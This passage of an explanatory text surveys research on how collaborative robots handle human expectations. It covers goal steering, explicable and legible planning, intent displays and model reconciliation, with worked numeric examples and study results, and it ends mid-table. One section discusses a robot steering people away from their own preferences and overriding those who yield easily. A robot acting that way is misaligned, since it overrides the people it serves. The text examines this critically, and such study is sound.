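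When a robot and a person carry a table together, the robot has a practical reason to compromise, since the table won't move if they push in opposite directions. A joystick-controlled arm moves only when the robot moves it, so a robot rewarded only for completing the task would ignore a person who disagreed. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward while the robot appears to be pursuing a different goal from the person's.

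Suppose the left bottle is worth 10 points, the right one 20, and one attempt to change the person's mind has a penalty of 3. If the robot tries once and then gives in, its expected score is:

20α + 10(1 − α) − 3 = 7 + 10α

Following the person from the start earns 10, so the attempt is worthwhile if α is above 0.3. These numbers are illustrative. The full method plans over many steps while it learns α from the person's responses.

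In an experiment with 51 people, teams performed significantly better with this method than with a robot that always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot stayed high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also reports better performance than when only the robot adapted, with similar trust ratings, both for carrying objects and for moving around people. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) develops the idea further by applying a form of team steering to *Overcooked* with two or three players.

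The case for steering is strongest when the person lacks a fact. Someone who picks an unstable grasp or stacks a heavy box on a fragile one doesn't want the result, so a robot that obeys them follows their immediate choice but works against their real goal. People may also not know about a better way until the robot shows them.

However, Nikolaidis and colleagues say that the robot guides people "sometimes against the human's own preference", and their model assumes that the robot has correct information about which goal is best. That assumption is reasonable if one bottle is too heavy to lift. But the person in the feeding study who wanted a marshmallow hadn't made a mistake. If the designer's reward leaves out such a preference, the robot will treat the preference as an error.

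The model also treats someone who has been persuaded the same as someone who has given up, because α reflects only whether they switch. The robot therefore most often overrides the people who yield most easily. How often this happens depends on the penalty the designer chose. If the penalty were 1 instead of 3 in the example above, the robot would try to redirect anyone with an α above 0.1. High trust ratings don't remove this objection, since people can trust a robot that has led them away from what they wanted, especially if they never noticed.

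Ghose and colleagues raise the more practical objection that methods for influencing people's goals assume people are unsure and open to influence, which is wrong when people know what they want. A robot with a good reason to change someone's goal could instead state the reason and let the person choose. Most participants in Natarajan and colleagues' first study preferred something close to this, a robot that stopped them, explained why and left the next move to them.

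## How can a system choose a plan its partner expects?

A robot that has the right goal can still surprise its partner, as in the blocked-aisle example. To avoid this, the robot can look for a plan that works under its own model and also makes sense under the person's model of the robot. Planning researchers call such a plan *explicable*.

In its simplest form, the explicability score that Sreedharan and colleagues use is:

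explicability of a plan = −(the distance from the plan to the nearest expected plan)

A plan that the person expects scores 0, and other plans score lower the further they are from any expected plan. The expected plans are usually the most efficient ones, given what the person believes about the robot. This assumes that the person can work out the most efficient plan, which is more plausible for a task involving two shelves than for one involving a warehouse.

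### Three routes

Because the expected plan may be expensive or impossible, the robot looks for the plan, among those it can execute, with the lowest value of:

cost + w × distance from the nearest expected plan

The weight w is the extra cost the robot will accept to come one unit closer to what the person expects.

Suppose the robot has to deliver a packed kit to the far end of the building. A route through a storeroom has a cost of 8 but a distance of 5 from the nearest expected route. A short detour has a cost of 10 and a distance of 1, and the route the person expects has a cost of 14.

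| Route | Cost | Distance | Total at w = 0.25 | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 8 | 5 | 9.25 | 13 | 33 |
| Short detour | 10 | 1 | 10.25 | 11 | 15 |
| Expected route | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The storeroom route has the lowest total when w is below 0.5, the detour when w is between 0.5 and 4, and the expected route when w is above 4. The detour cuts the storeroom route's distance from the expected route by four fifths and adds 2 to the cost. Taking the expected route removes the last fifth but adds another 4. A robot that compared only its lowest-cost route with the expected one would never choose the detour, and would switch from the first to the second at w = 1.2.

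The task itself does not determine what w should be. The appropriate value also depends on the units of distance. If the designer divided every distance by 5, the two thresholds would move to 2.5 and 20, although the routes would be just as surprising as before.

### What makes two plans similar

The simplest way to measure how far a plan is from what a partner expects is to compare costs. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a plan is explicable if, in the person's model, it costs about as much as the best plan. This measure detects a pointless detour, but not a strange plan that costs the same as a normal one.

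Another measure compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

action distance = 1 − (the number of actions in both plans ÷ the number of different actions in either plan)

This measure ignores order. *State-sequence distance* accounts for it by comparing the facts that hold after each step and averaging the differences. If one plan is longer, each of its extra steps counts as completely different.

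Suppose the person expects the robot to fetch tape and then bandages from the near shelf. Every trip takes the same effort, except that going to the far shelf adds 2. The only facts that matter are what is in the box.

| What the robot does | Extra cost | Action distance | State-sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches bandages from the near shelf, then tape | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fetches tape, then bandages from the far shelf | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

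In the first plan, the box contains the wrong item after the first trip and the right items after the second, so the average difference is 0.5. The second plan and the expected one share one of three different actions, but the box always contains what the person expects. Someone waiting for the tape would mind the first plan more, while someone watching the robot cross the room might find the second plan stranger.

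### Searching with a known human model

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, used people's ratings to learn how such distances relate to what people find odd. They combined action distance and state-sequence distance with *causal-link distance*, which compares how each action makes the next one possible. Their method assumes that the robot already has a model of what people expect:

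1. A planner finds the cheapest plans under the person's model. These are the expected plans.
2. People watch sample robot plans and mark whether each action makes sense. A plan's score is the share of its actions that do.
3. A regression model learns to predict this score from the plan's three distances to the nearest expected plan.
4. The robot searches for plans that work in its own model, using the predicted score as a guide and staying within a maximum cost.

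The last step, called *reconciliation search*, continues after it finds a plan and collects better ones as it goes, because one more action can make a sensible plan look odd. In the paper's example, a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated self-driving car. They asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes, and 16 wanted it to stay in the centre of its lane otherwise. The researchers based the human model on the majority answers and left out two questions on which the drivers were divided. A car that follows this model may therefore still surprise a passenger who disagrees with the majority.

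The drivers also provided 159 ratings of 40 plans. The best regression model accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, but the paper doesn't report whether it was tested on plans outside its training data. The test with new problems is better evidence. Ten people rated the planner's optimal plan and the explicable plan for each of 13 problems, and the explicable plan had the higher average score in all 13. In six of the problems both plans were optimal, so the car could behave more sensibly just by choosing well among optimal plans.

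In a second test, a real robot delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices in an office. Its most efficient plan put a cup on the same tray as a device, while the explicable plan carried them separately. Nine people gave the explicable plans higher scores across eight new problems, but all of these plans were less efficient.

People had good reason to expect separate trips here, because a cup can tip over. The shared tray had a higher penalty in the human model because of that risk. If the robot's own model gives too little weight to spills, the designer should correct it. Otherwise, the robot will avoid the risk only when it puts enough weight on looking sensible.

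### Learning from labels

If nobody can write down what people expect, the robot can learn directly from what they find odd. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues assumed that people make sense of an action by linking it to a task. For example, someone watching a rover might label its actions "collect", "store" or "observe". If the rover drives away from the storage area and then straight back, the observer might find no label that fits. A plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that have a label.

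Zhang and colleagues trained a *conditional random field*, a model that labels each item in a sequence using the item and its neighbours. The planner estimates how each partial plan might continue, predicts the labels, and combines the resulting score with the plan's cost to decide what to explore next. The planner does not need an explicit model of what the person believes about the robot.

The researchers tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, so the robot might move two light blocks onto a heavy one even when moving the heavy block would have taken fewer steps. People couldn't tell the heavy blocks from the light ones by looking. The researchers started with 23 labelled plans for three-block towers and expanded them to about 15,000 training examples by renaming the blocks.

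Thirteen people then labelled videos of the robot building towers of three to five blocks. They found 97.3% of the actions explicable when the planner used the learned labels, compared with 77.8% when it considered only cost. They also rated the plans made with the learned labels easier to understand, at 9.65 out of 10 compared with 6.92. However, the researchers chose test problems in which the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the lowest-cost plan was already the most explicable, so the average benefit in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

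In simulated rover problems, the learned model's predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true scores. That may be accurate enough to reject a very strange plan, but not to choose between two similar ones. When the planner aimed for *predictability*, meaning that an observer can tell what comes next, explicability also improved, and the plans were about 6.5% longer on average.

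The share of labelled actions is a crude measure of how surprising a plan is. A plan with two confusing actions out of ten scores 0.8. Adding ten sensible actions raises the score to 0.9, but the original two are still just as confusing. Zhang and colleagues think such padding is unlikely to work, because people judge an action in context and may find the extra ones pointless. The score also counts every confusing action equally, whether the robot blinks the wrong light or swerves towards someone.

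### When the person is part of the plan

The people in these studies only watched, but a partner at the packing table also acts, and each side's actions affect what the other does next. In *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (2018), Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues extended the labelling method to plans that include both partners' actions. In a simulated disaster, a person told a robot where to go next, using a map that didn't show obstacles the robot could detect. The robot planned for both of them and replanned whenever the person departed from the plan.

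The researchers collected 34 runs for training, asking the person after each robot action whether it made sense. They then compared three kinds of plan on four new problems:

| Plan | Share of actions counted as explicable |
|---|---|
| Generated with the learned labels | 0.820 |
| Made by people interacting with a robot that considered only cost | 0.811 |
| Generated by a planner that considered only cost | 0.672 |

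The generated plans scored about the same as the plans people made with the robot. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.1%, but the scores it reports differ by 0.9 percentage points. The generated plans scored higher than the cost-only planner's on two of the four problems and tied with them on the other two.

These scores are also hard to interpret because every human action counted as explicable. Suppose a plan has six robot actions, three of them inexplicable. Its score is 0.5, but adding four commands from the person raises it to 0.7. A planner can therefore improve its score by having the person give more commands, which a busy partner may not want. The paper doesn't say whether people or the learned model labelled the robot's actions in the generated plans. If the model did, the plans were scored by the same model the planner used to choose them.

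At best, the measure estimates how many of the team's actions would make sense to the person. Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that such plans could make teamwork more efficient, but acknowledge that they didn't test whether the plans reduced the person's mental effort or the robot's need to replan.

### Expectations change during the task

All these methods treat the person's beliefs about the robot as fixed while it carries out the plan, but in practice people learn from what they see. Suppose the person at the packing table thinks there is a 10% chance that the aisle is blocked. They expect the robot to turn towards the tools with probability 0.9 if the aisle is blocked and 0.05 if it is clear. The first turn is surprising because its overall probability is only 0.14. After seeing it, the person should raise their belief in a blockage to 0.67 by Bayes' rule. If the same probabilities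 apply to the next step of the detour, that step has a probability of 0.62. The robot can't avoid the first surprise, but a method that ignores this learning would count every later step as equally surprising.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) built this kind of learning into the planner. The robot keeps a probability for each set of beliefs the person might have about it, and predicts how each action would change those probabilities. It scores each action by how likely the person would be to expect it at that moment, averages the scores, and subtracts a weighted cost.

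In their example, a robot collects valuables from a burning building and avoids long corridors near the fire. Once the person has seen it avoid one such corridor, they may conclude that it stays away from fire altogether. The most efficient plan would later take the robot through a short passage beside the flames, which would now confuse them. Because the robot's earlier behaviour has created a new expectation, the *active explicable* plan goes around the passage, even though this is slightly less efficient.

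Hanni and Zhang tested the idea with 60 people, who watched a taxi's schedule one pickup at a time. Guests who were further away paid double. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but in fact traffic was heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules:

| Schedule | Guests collected | Payoff | Modelled explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | Two far, two near | 5.2 | 0.123 |
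| Explicable, with fixed expectations | Four far | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active explicable | One far, three near | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The schedule that matched people's initial expectations lost money and left them wrongly believing that traffic was light. The active schedule earned only 1.0 less than the best possible payoff, and people who watched it came to believe that traffic was heavy. The cheapest schedule switched between far and near guests, and people drew mixed conclusions from it.

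People also reported a lower workload with the active schedule than with the most efficient one (p = 0.016). The evidence for a difference from the fixed-expectation schedule was weaker (p = 0.064). The explicability figures come from the researchers' model, and the study covered only one scenario, so its results are better evidence that people update their beliefs than that they found the active schedule more sensible. The method also assumes that the person sees every action, but someone who is counting tablets doesn't.

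### When the expected plan is unsafe

If the person expects an impossible route, such as the commander's route through the collapsed passage, the robot won't choose it, because it considers only plans that work in its own model. It can still look for a workable plan similar to the one the person expects.

A dangerous plan is a harder case, because the robot may be able to carry it out. Suppose the expected route in the delivery example has a cost of 14 because it passes under a damaged shelf. If w is above 4, the robot will go under the shelf to avoid surprising people. Lowering w would prevent this, but would also make the robot less likely to take the expected route when it is harmless.

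Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, instead let the designer set a separate safety bound. With a maximum cost of 12 in the delivery example, the robot never takes the expected route, however large w is. It can still take the detour, which is the closest safe option. The bound only guards against risks that the cost measures, so a cost based on travel time and battery use wouldn't rule out the damaged shelf.

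Hanni and colleagues' method produces a *Pareto set*, which contains the options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In the delivery example, both the storeroom and the detour would be in the set, because one is more efficient and the other is closer to what the person expects. The researchers developed an exact method that finds the whole set and a faster one that finds a single member, and they tested their approach in simulations and on physical robots.

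Safety is also harder to guarantee when the robot can't be sure what its actions will do. If people might step into the aisle, for example, the robot needs a *policy*, which specifies what to do in every situation it might reach. The same policy can lead to different routes on different days, so comparing two fixed routes isn't enough. *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), by Gong and Zhang, addresses the trade-off between how well a policy performs and how closely it matches the behaviour a partner expects.

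A robot that learns its policy by trial and error may also do something dangerous while it is still learning. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) therefore aim to limit safety risks both during and after learning. Such limits are still needed when people give the robot feedback. *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases* warns that biased feedback can lead an agent away from what its designers intended. For example, people who underestimate how easily a cup tips over might teach the robot to carry a full tray too fast.

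### Changing the room instead of the plan

If the robot does the same job every day, it may be easier to change the surroundings so that people expect its best plan. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. The robot goes round the tables because it can't fit between them, but customers don't know that it can't fit and expect it to take the shorter path. If there were barriers between the tables, customers would expect the longer route, and the robot wouldn't have to change its behaviour.

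A designer has to weigh the one-off cost of the barriers against the repeated cost of surprising people or taking more expensive routes. The calculation also allows for people getting used to the robot. In the restaurant example, each repetition has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so ten surprising trips count as about 6.5:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

The researchers' algorithm considered all 64 combinations of six possible barriers. It chose no barriers when the robot would serve a customer only once, but chose some when the robot might serve each customer up to ten times. The researchers set the costs used in the calculation and didn't test how real customers would react.

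The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot. At w = 2, its best choice is the detour, with a total of 12 per trip. If a sign or a marked lane made the storeroom the expected route, the total would fall to 8. If making that change added a one-time 30, the saving of 4 per trip would exceed it on the eighth trip. This calculation ignores that people would gradually get used to the storeroom route anyway.

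Redesign can also restrict a robot too much. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable but can't do its job. A change that helps with one task may hinder another, so they recommend combining redesign with explicable planning. At the packing table, a barrier makes sense if the aisle will be closed for months. If someone will move the pallet by lunchtime, the robot needs a quicker way to make its detour understandable.

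## How can its actions show what it is about to do?

When a pallet blocks the aisle, the robot has only one good route, and that route looks wrong to the person watching. More often, the robot can choose among several routes, and its partner can infer more from some than from others. A route's *legibility* is how quickly an observer can identify the robot's true goal from its actions, and its *predictability* is how easily an observer can foresee the rest of the plan.

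Sreedharan and colleagues score predictability as 1 divided by the number of ways the observer thinks the robot might finish a plan it has begun. For example, the bandages might be three squares ahead of the robot and one to the left, so there are four shortest routes. If the robot steps left first, only one of them remains, and the score is 1. If it steps forward first, three remain, and the score is 1/3. All four routes are equally efficient, so they are all explicable, but the forward step is less predictable. It is still legible if nothing else is stored in that direction, because it already reveals the goal.

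Small grid examples in Sreedharan and colleagues' book further show how these properties differ. In one, the robot has three possible goals, and a path that keeps all three likely at first is not legible. In another, the robot avoids the straight path to its goal because its arm might hit a wall. The observer doesn't know about the arm, so the robot's path is inexplicable. The path is still predictable once the robot has set off, because the robot can't go backwards and has only one way left to finish.

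Researchers who study robot arms use "predictable" in a slightly different sense, to describe a movement that matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. This is close to what planning researchers call "explicable."

### How an observer guesses the goal

The person watching faces the same problem as a robot that infers a person's goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, based their model of the observer on the assumption that the robot moves efficiently. A goal then loses probability as the path seen so far becomes a wasteful way to reach it:

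waste for a goal = cost of the path so far + lowest cost of finishing from here − lowest cost from the start

probability of a goal = prior × exp(−waste) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals)

Suppose the robot's arm is reaching for bandages right beside the tape, and the observer at first considers the two equally likely targets. Partway through a direct reach, the waste is 0 for the bandages and 0.4 for the tape, so the observer is only 60% sure the robot wants the bandages. If the arm instead swings out on the side away from the tape, the waste is 0.5 for the bandages and 2.5 for the tape, and the observer is 88% sure.

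The swing is more legible but less efficient, so someone who knew the goal would expect it less. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. A legible motion planner chooses the movement with the highest average probability that an observer would assign to the true goal. It gives more weight to the early part of the movement, because the goal becomes clear towards the end whatever the robot does.

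### Making tea with a robot

The early tests used online videos, so they couldn't show whether legible movement helps people who have work to do. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested that in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three kinds of movement: legible, predictable and *functional*. Functional movement only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. All the movements took the same amount of time.

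The important measure was coordination time, the time from the robot's first movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. When the two possible cups were close together, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because the direct reach already made the goal clear.

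Fifteen people finished the whole order sooner with legible movement, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check. Functional movement did much worse than the other two, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so that result reflects a bad case.

Twelve people preferred the legible movement and tended to rate it as more predictable, although it was less efficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, believing afterwards that they would have expected whichever movement made the job easier. In an online follow-up, 16 people first imagined how the robot would move and then watched both versions, with no cup to guess. They chose the predictable movement about 70% of the time. Answers to a questionnaire after a shared task may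 therefore reflect how well the task went more than what people expected beforehand.

### How much exaggeration is too much

The formula above overestimates how sure people become when a movement is wild. It bases the observer's certainty only on the difference between the two amounts of waste, so a swing that wastes 5 for the bandages and 9 for the tape should make the observer 98% sure. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how surprising a movement can become. In its tests with novices, legibility rose as long as the movement stayed within the limit. Beyond it, people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal.

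*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) models an observer who allows that the robot may have malfunctioned or may be doing something the observer hasn't thought of. Under this "unknown" hypothesis, every behaviour has the same small probability, as if the robot were moving at random. The observer considers this hypothesis more likely whenever the behaviour poorly fits every goal they have in mind.

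With this addition, all three measures come from one inference. Explicability is the total probability of every hypothesis except the unknown one. Legibility is the probability the observer gives to the true goal. Predictability is the probability that the observer foresees how the robot will finish. The table applies these measures to the reaching arm. The unknown hypothesis has a constant weight of 0.05, and each object has a starting weight of 1.

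| Movement towards the bandages | Legibility with two goals only | Legibility with the unknown hypothesis | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 60% | 58% | 97% |
| Moderate swing | 88% | 82% | 93% |
| Wild swing | 98% | 12% | 12% |

The moderate swing is now the most legible movement. In this account, legibility can't exceed explicability, so an inexplicable movement is also illegible. Predictability can exceed explicability, because a robot that has behaved strangely may still have only one way left to finish.

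Sreedharan and colleagues tested the link between legibility and explicability online, using pictures of an office robot that couldn't turn back. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing something else. Of the 31 people who saw the robot take the expected path, 28 correctly said it was fetching coffee. Another 30 saw it take a long detour that put the mail out of reach, and 27 of them concluded that it was fetching neither. The detour would have been strong evidence for coffee if those were the only two possible goals. But the instructions had mentioned other tasks and the pictures included a plant and a bin, so people had alternatives in mind, as they would in most real rooms.

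In another of their experiments, 22 people compared two detours that were equally far from the expected path. They found the detour on the map with more good routes more surprising (8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.6; p = 0.04). An explicability score based only on distance to the nearest expected plan would miss this effect.

The right amount of exaggeration probably depends on the task. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to adjust it smoothly, but the experiments used only simulated reaching and no human observers.

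### Legible plans from standard planners

A robot that runs errands has to choose whole actions as well as arm movements. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a method that needs no specially built planner:

1. A standard planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal.
2. The robot translates each plan into the observer's view of the task, which may lack some of the details.
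3. After each step of a plan, it estimates how probable the observer would find each goal, by comparing plan costs much as Ramírez and Geffner do.
4. It averages the results over all the steps, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest score.

Persiani and Hellström tried this on nine standard planning domains, with four possible goals in each problem. The results below compare the chosen plan with the optimal one when the observer sees every detail.

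| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Block stacking | 2.44 times | 6.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Kitchen | 1.43 times | 1.26 times | 1.16 times | 1.11 times |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

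With a penalty ten times larger, the method produced nearly optimal plans but almost no gain in legibility. The small penalty worked well for logistics, but block-stacking plans were still two and a half times as long as necessary.

Without the penalty, some plans raised their scores by looping. The modelled observer considers only the four listed goals and not the possibility of a malfunction, which a person might well suspect after watching a robot stack and unstack the same blocks. No people took part, and the same model chose and scored the plans, so the gains show only that the search works.

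### Which intention to show

Legible motion can also convey information the person doesn't need. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people and a robot moving towards each other in a hallway two metres wide. Heading straight for one end of the hallway rules out the other, so the most predictable path is also the most legible, and signalling the destination adds nothing. The pedestrian instead needs to know which side the robot will pass on.

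Forty-five people met the robot repeatedly under five strategies. Their walking speed changed less abruptly when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination. They also rated the robot as more competent, but only if it adapted its choice of side to theirs. If it stuck to a side chosen at random, they walked more smoothly but didn't rate it significantly higher. None of the strategies significantly changed how quickly people felt they could tell where the robot wanted to go, perhaps because the question seemed to be about the destination. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible movement still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently improve.

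In shared autonomy, it helps if the robot's movements reveal its guess about the person's goal. The person can then let go of the joystick if the guess is right, or correct it early if it is wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that favours movements which fit the inferred goal much better than the closest rival goal. Twenty people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets, and halfway there they had to say which target the assistant had inferred. With ordinary assistance they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With legible assistance they were right 96% or 99% of the time, depending on its strength, though some people found the stronger version too assertive.

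Fifteen people then used a real robot arm. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27% but increased the average reach time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Liu, Li and colleagues did not test what happens when the assistant is confident but wrong, which is when an early signal would be most valuable. They warn that legible assistance could be harder for the person to overrule.

### Displaying the next moves

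A robot's movement can't reveal its goal if the only available route is ambiguous, as it is when the pallet blocks the aisle. The robot could display its intent instead, for example by drawing its route on a map or in a headset. This takes extra equipment and some of the person's attention. The robot also needs a plan to display, but many agents trained by reinforcement learning choose one action at a time without forming a plan that a person could read.

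Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate model to predict an agent's actions from the outside, without changing the agent itself. The model learned from recordings of the agent playing *Overcooked* with a copy of itself and with other artificial partners of varying skill. During a game, the model used the last ten time steps to predict the agent's next three actions, which appeared on the person's screen as a trail of arrows and icons.

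Eighty-seven people each played in five kitchens, once with a self-play agent and once with a Fictitious Co-Play agent in each. One group saw the predictions, one saw random arrows and one saw neither. The predictions significantly raised team scores with both kinds of agent in four kitchens, while random arrows had no clear effect. In those four kitchens, people who saw the predictions also felt better able to anticipate their partner. Scores didn't rise in the fifth kitchen, Clear Division, where one player naturally filled the pots while the other served, and their paths hardly crossed.

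The predictor was usually less accurate with real people than with artificial partners. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy fell in eight of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, but their figures show a fall in seven. The largest fall was for the self-play agent in a kitchen called Matrix, from 76% to 60%. People behave in more varied ways than the training partners did, and the agent's next move depends partly on what its partner does.

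Scores rose with the display in Matrix, where the predictions were poor, but not in Clear Division, where they were right about 80% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't explain where the display helped. As with the widely spaced teacups, people gained little from a signal when they could already tell what their partner would do.

Three arrows also show only the robot's next few steps. At the packing table, they would show the robot heading for the tools, but the person can already see where it is heading. To keep the person from calling it back, the robot would have to display the whole route to the bandages, or just the word "bandages".

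## When should it explain instead of conforming?

If the robot said only "bandages," the person would know where it was going, but not why it was heading past the tools. If it added that a pallet was blocking the aisle, the route would make sense too. In *model reconciliation*, the robot keeps its best plan and corrects the parts of the person's model of it that make the plan look wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* introduced the method in 2017 because earlier planners had justified their plans only in terms of their own models, and such a justification may mean little to someone whose model is different.

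The robot looks for a set of corrections after which:

cost of the robot's plan in the person's model = lowest cost of any plan in the person's model

Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. After the corrections, the person can't think of a better plan than the robot's, provided they can plan as well as the robot does. The basic method also assumes that the robot knows the person's model exactly.

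### The smallest sufficient explanation

The 2017 paper's example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which may topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm (which also lowers its torso), drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know any of this expects Fetch to drive without tucking in its arm first.

The search for an explanation starts from the person's model. It tries one correction at a time, then pairs, and so on until the robot's plan looks best:

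| What the robot tells the person | Best plan in the person's model | Does the robot's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, drive, put down | No |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | Pick up, drive, put down | No |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, lower torso, drive, put down | No |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck arm, drive, put down | Yes |

An explanation is *complete* if it makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model. The last row is a *minimally complete* explanation, because no smaller set of corrections would make the plan optimal in that model.

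An explanation can stop working if the person learns more. Suppose they later read that driving requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so they expect two separate steps, and the robot's plan seems to be missing one. A *monotonic* explanation remains complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here it consists of two facts: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and driving requires either a tucked arm or a lowered torso. To find a minimal monotonic explanation, the algorithm starts from the robot's model and finds how many facts it can safely leave out.

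Minimal explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In tests with simulated planetary rovers, the person's model was wrong in ten ways, but one or two corrections were enough. Finding a minimal explanation is slow, because each set of corrections creates a new planning problem, and ten differences give 1,024 possible sets. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A version that replaces the optimality check with simpler tests can be faster, but it doesn't guarantee a complete explanation.

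The person can make the robot's plan easier to explain by asking why it didn't do what they expected, since the robot then has to compare its plan with only that alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. For example, if the person asks why the robot didn't use the main aisle, the planner looks for a plan that uses it.

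Requiring an optimal plan may also be too strict. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions this requirement, partly because no algorithm can always find optimal plans for hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with continuous change. In *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), an explanation has to make the robot's plan look closer in cost to the plan the person expects, but the costs don't have to be equal.

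### Weighing an explanation against a detour

Explanations take time and attention, so the robot has to compare them with the cost of conforming. In the earlier delivery example, the robot could take an efficient but surprising storeroom route, a short detour or the route the person expected. Suppose it can also explain the storeroom route, which removes the surprise but adds to the cost. The best choice depends on w, the weight on surprise:

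| Weight w | If explaining adds 1.5 | If explaining adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Storeroom, no explanation | Storeroom, no explanation |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Storeroom, with explanation | Storeroom, no explanation |
| 0.5 to 2 | Storeroom, with explanation | Short detour |
| Above 2 | Storeroom, with explanation | Storeroom, with explanation |

If explaining adds less than 2.5, the detour is never the best choice. If it adds more than 6, the robot should never explain, because even the expected route has a lower total. The right choice can therefore change with the person's workload. At w = 1, the robot should explain if the person is free to listen and explaining adds 1.5, but take the detour if the person is counting tablets and the interruption raises that to 4.

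Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built this trade-off into a planner called MEGA. It requires the plan to look optimal once the person has heard the explanation, and minimises:

number of corrections + weight × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

This weight applies to the robot's extra cost, so a low weight favours conforming and a high one favours explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more general version that also allows some surprise to remain, as in the delivery example.

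In a demonstration, a robot had to take a photograph inside a damaged building, and the commander expected it to take a route that was now blocked. The robot's best plan needed three corrections to the commander's map, one to show the blocked path and two to show new openings. With a lower weight, MEGA selected a plan in which the robot cleared some rubble and took a different route, which needed only the correction about the blocked path. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations required an explanation.

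MEGA is too slow to run from scratch during a task if the two models differ in many ways. With ten differences, its slowest test took more than an hour and a half. But the search is the same for every weight, so the robot can do most of the work beforehand and choose a plan once it knows how busy the person is.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) instead treats explaining as another action, like driving or lifting, which lets a standard planner decide what to say as well as what to do. Such a planner can also account for what the person will learn by watching. If the robot's route passes a window through which the person can see the pallet, the robot doesn't have to mention the pallet.

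### How people used the explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a 2018 study with the same main title as the original paper, tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first experiment, students played the robot and explained 12 plans each by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. The twelve students who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. The ten who were told to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. In both groups, more people thought map changes were necessary than thought they were sufficient. Some also compared the costs of different routes.

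In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested one usually reached the right conclusion, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

Chakraborti and colleagues used the same game to study balanced plans, which are partway between the robot's best plan and the one the person expects:

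| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
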